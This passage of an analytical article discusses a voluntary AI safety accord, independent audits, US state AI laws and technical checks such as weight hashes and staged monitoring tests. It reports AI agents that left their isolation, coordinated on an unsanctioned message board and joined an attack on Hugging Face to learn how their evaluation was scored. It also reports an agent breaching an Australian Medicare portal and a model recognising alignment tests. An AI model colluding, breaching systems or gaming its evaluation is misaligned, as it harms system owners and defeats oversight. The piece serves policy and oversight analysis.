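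Companies may also find the accord hard to ignore, even though it has no penalties. Barbry told AFP that they cannot simply dismiss a voluntary code while calls for regulation are growing louder. The accord itself allows for a later law on the same subjects.

But companies that make a promise to avoid regulation have less reason to keep it when regulation is unlikely, and Duball notes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The accord could then become a substitute for a law. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. A week before the signing, more than 20 countries, not including the United States, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

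Another weakness is that Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. If audits turn out to be slow and expensive, these companies can avoid them, and a signatory that takes them seriously may feel at a disadvantage. But the two companies will have a reason to join if customers value the audits.

### What outsiders and employees have revealed

A recent investigation of OpenAI's agents suggests what a good auditor might find. After the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the non-profit METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers.

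Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but it could hardly have learned about the agents' conversations and motives from its own systems. An auditor needs records from inside the developer to find such things. These findings also came after the damage. To prevent such an attack, an auditor would have had to check beforehand whether the agents were isolated, and keep checking.

Employees may know about problems earlier. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the attack. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor that interviewed those employees might have learned of the danger in time.

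Outsiders learned of another incident much later. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government, which ran the portal, did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Some of this detection lag of about three months may have passed before OpenAI itself noticed. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

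OpenAI deserves credit for these disclosures, and a company that published nothing might have had just as many incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported models reaching outside systems during tests. If auditors and the public treat every disclosure as proof of unusual carelessness, the most open companies will suffer most, and others will learn not to disclose incidents.

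Auditors also depend on employees being willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how the researchers had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

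Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control who shares sensitive information, but it could also use such rules to punish staff who tell an evaluator more than it would like. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees cannot be sure what they are allowed to say. An audit contract could reduce the uncertainty by stating what employees may tell the auditor and protecting those who share it.

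### What state law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply whether or not a company signed the accord. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the duties in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
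|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits. Its law gives auditors a deadline to finish, and one flaw of the accord is that it sets none. The accord should still put auditors inside companies about a year before the Illinois law does, if they start work soon after the companies hire them.

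The reporting deadlines in California and New York are much shorter than the three months that passed before the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach. But they cover only "critical" incidents, and a breach with minor direct effects might not count. A report to an American state also might not reach a foreign government whose system an AI agent had entered.

In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue for any of them. OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 20 minutes. Such a fine adds almost nothing to the penalty in the earlier model. The laws are more likely to work by making information public and giving a company's lawyers a reason to insist on accurate reports.

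State AI laws may not last, either. Congress has already tried to override them, and a future federal law could replace them with weaker or stronger duties.

### What technical checks could show

Outsiders can check some facts about AI development with little need to trust the company. One method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If a developer changes even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weights, the hash changes completely, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash. An auditor could record the hash of the model it tested and compare it with the hash of the model the developer later released. This would expose a developer that gave the auditor an early version and then sold a different one.

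A matching hash cannot show that the tests were any good. Developers update their models often, and a mismatch doesn't show whether they made a trivial correction or a dangerous change. Customers can't check the hash of most models themselves, because they use them over the internet and never hold the file. Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, but customers then have to trust the chip's maker. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has itself signed the accord.

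Other checks concern computing power. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks and uses a lot of electricity, so meters and chip records could help show that a data centre was idle during an agreed pause. They would be less useful if the data centre stayed busy for other reasons, because developers use the same kinds of chip to train models and to serve customers. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look a lot like ordinary use. Meters at declared data centres also would not detect training at one the company has not declared.

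An auditor could go further by asking for a complete record of a training run and repeating parts of it. Suppose a developer has falsified 10 per cent of the record, and the auditor repeats 30 segments chosen at random. The chance of including at least one false segment is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96 per cent.

Repeating a calculation on AI chips does not always give an identical result, so the auditor would have to allow for small differences or risk false alarms. A developer could also leave a training run out of its records. To catch that, the auditor would need to account for all of the developer's chips, including any it rented.

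The most immediately useful check for the accord may be to test each company's monitoring. An auditor could stage harmless incidents, such as an agent trying to open a forbidden file, and count how many the company notices. If the auditor stages 60 incidents and the company notices them all, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the company misses no more than about 5 per cent of similar incidents. Real incidents may be harder to notice, and a company that knew when to expect the staged ones could watch more closely then.

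Testing how the models themselves behave is harder, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Technical checks also reveal little about people's decisions. A hash would not have shown that OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns before the Hugging Face attack, or how their managers responded. An auditor would have needed to read the emails or talk to the people who wrote them.
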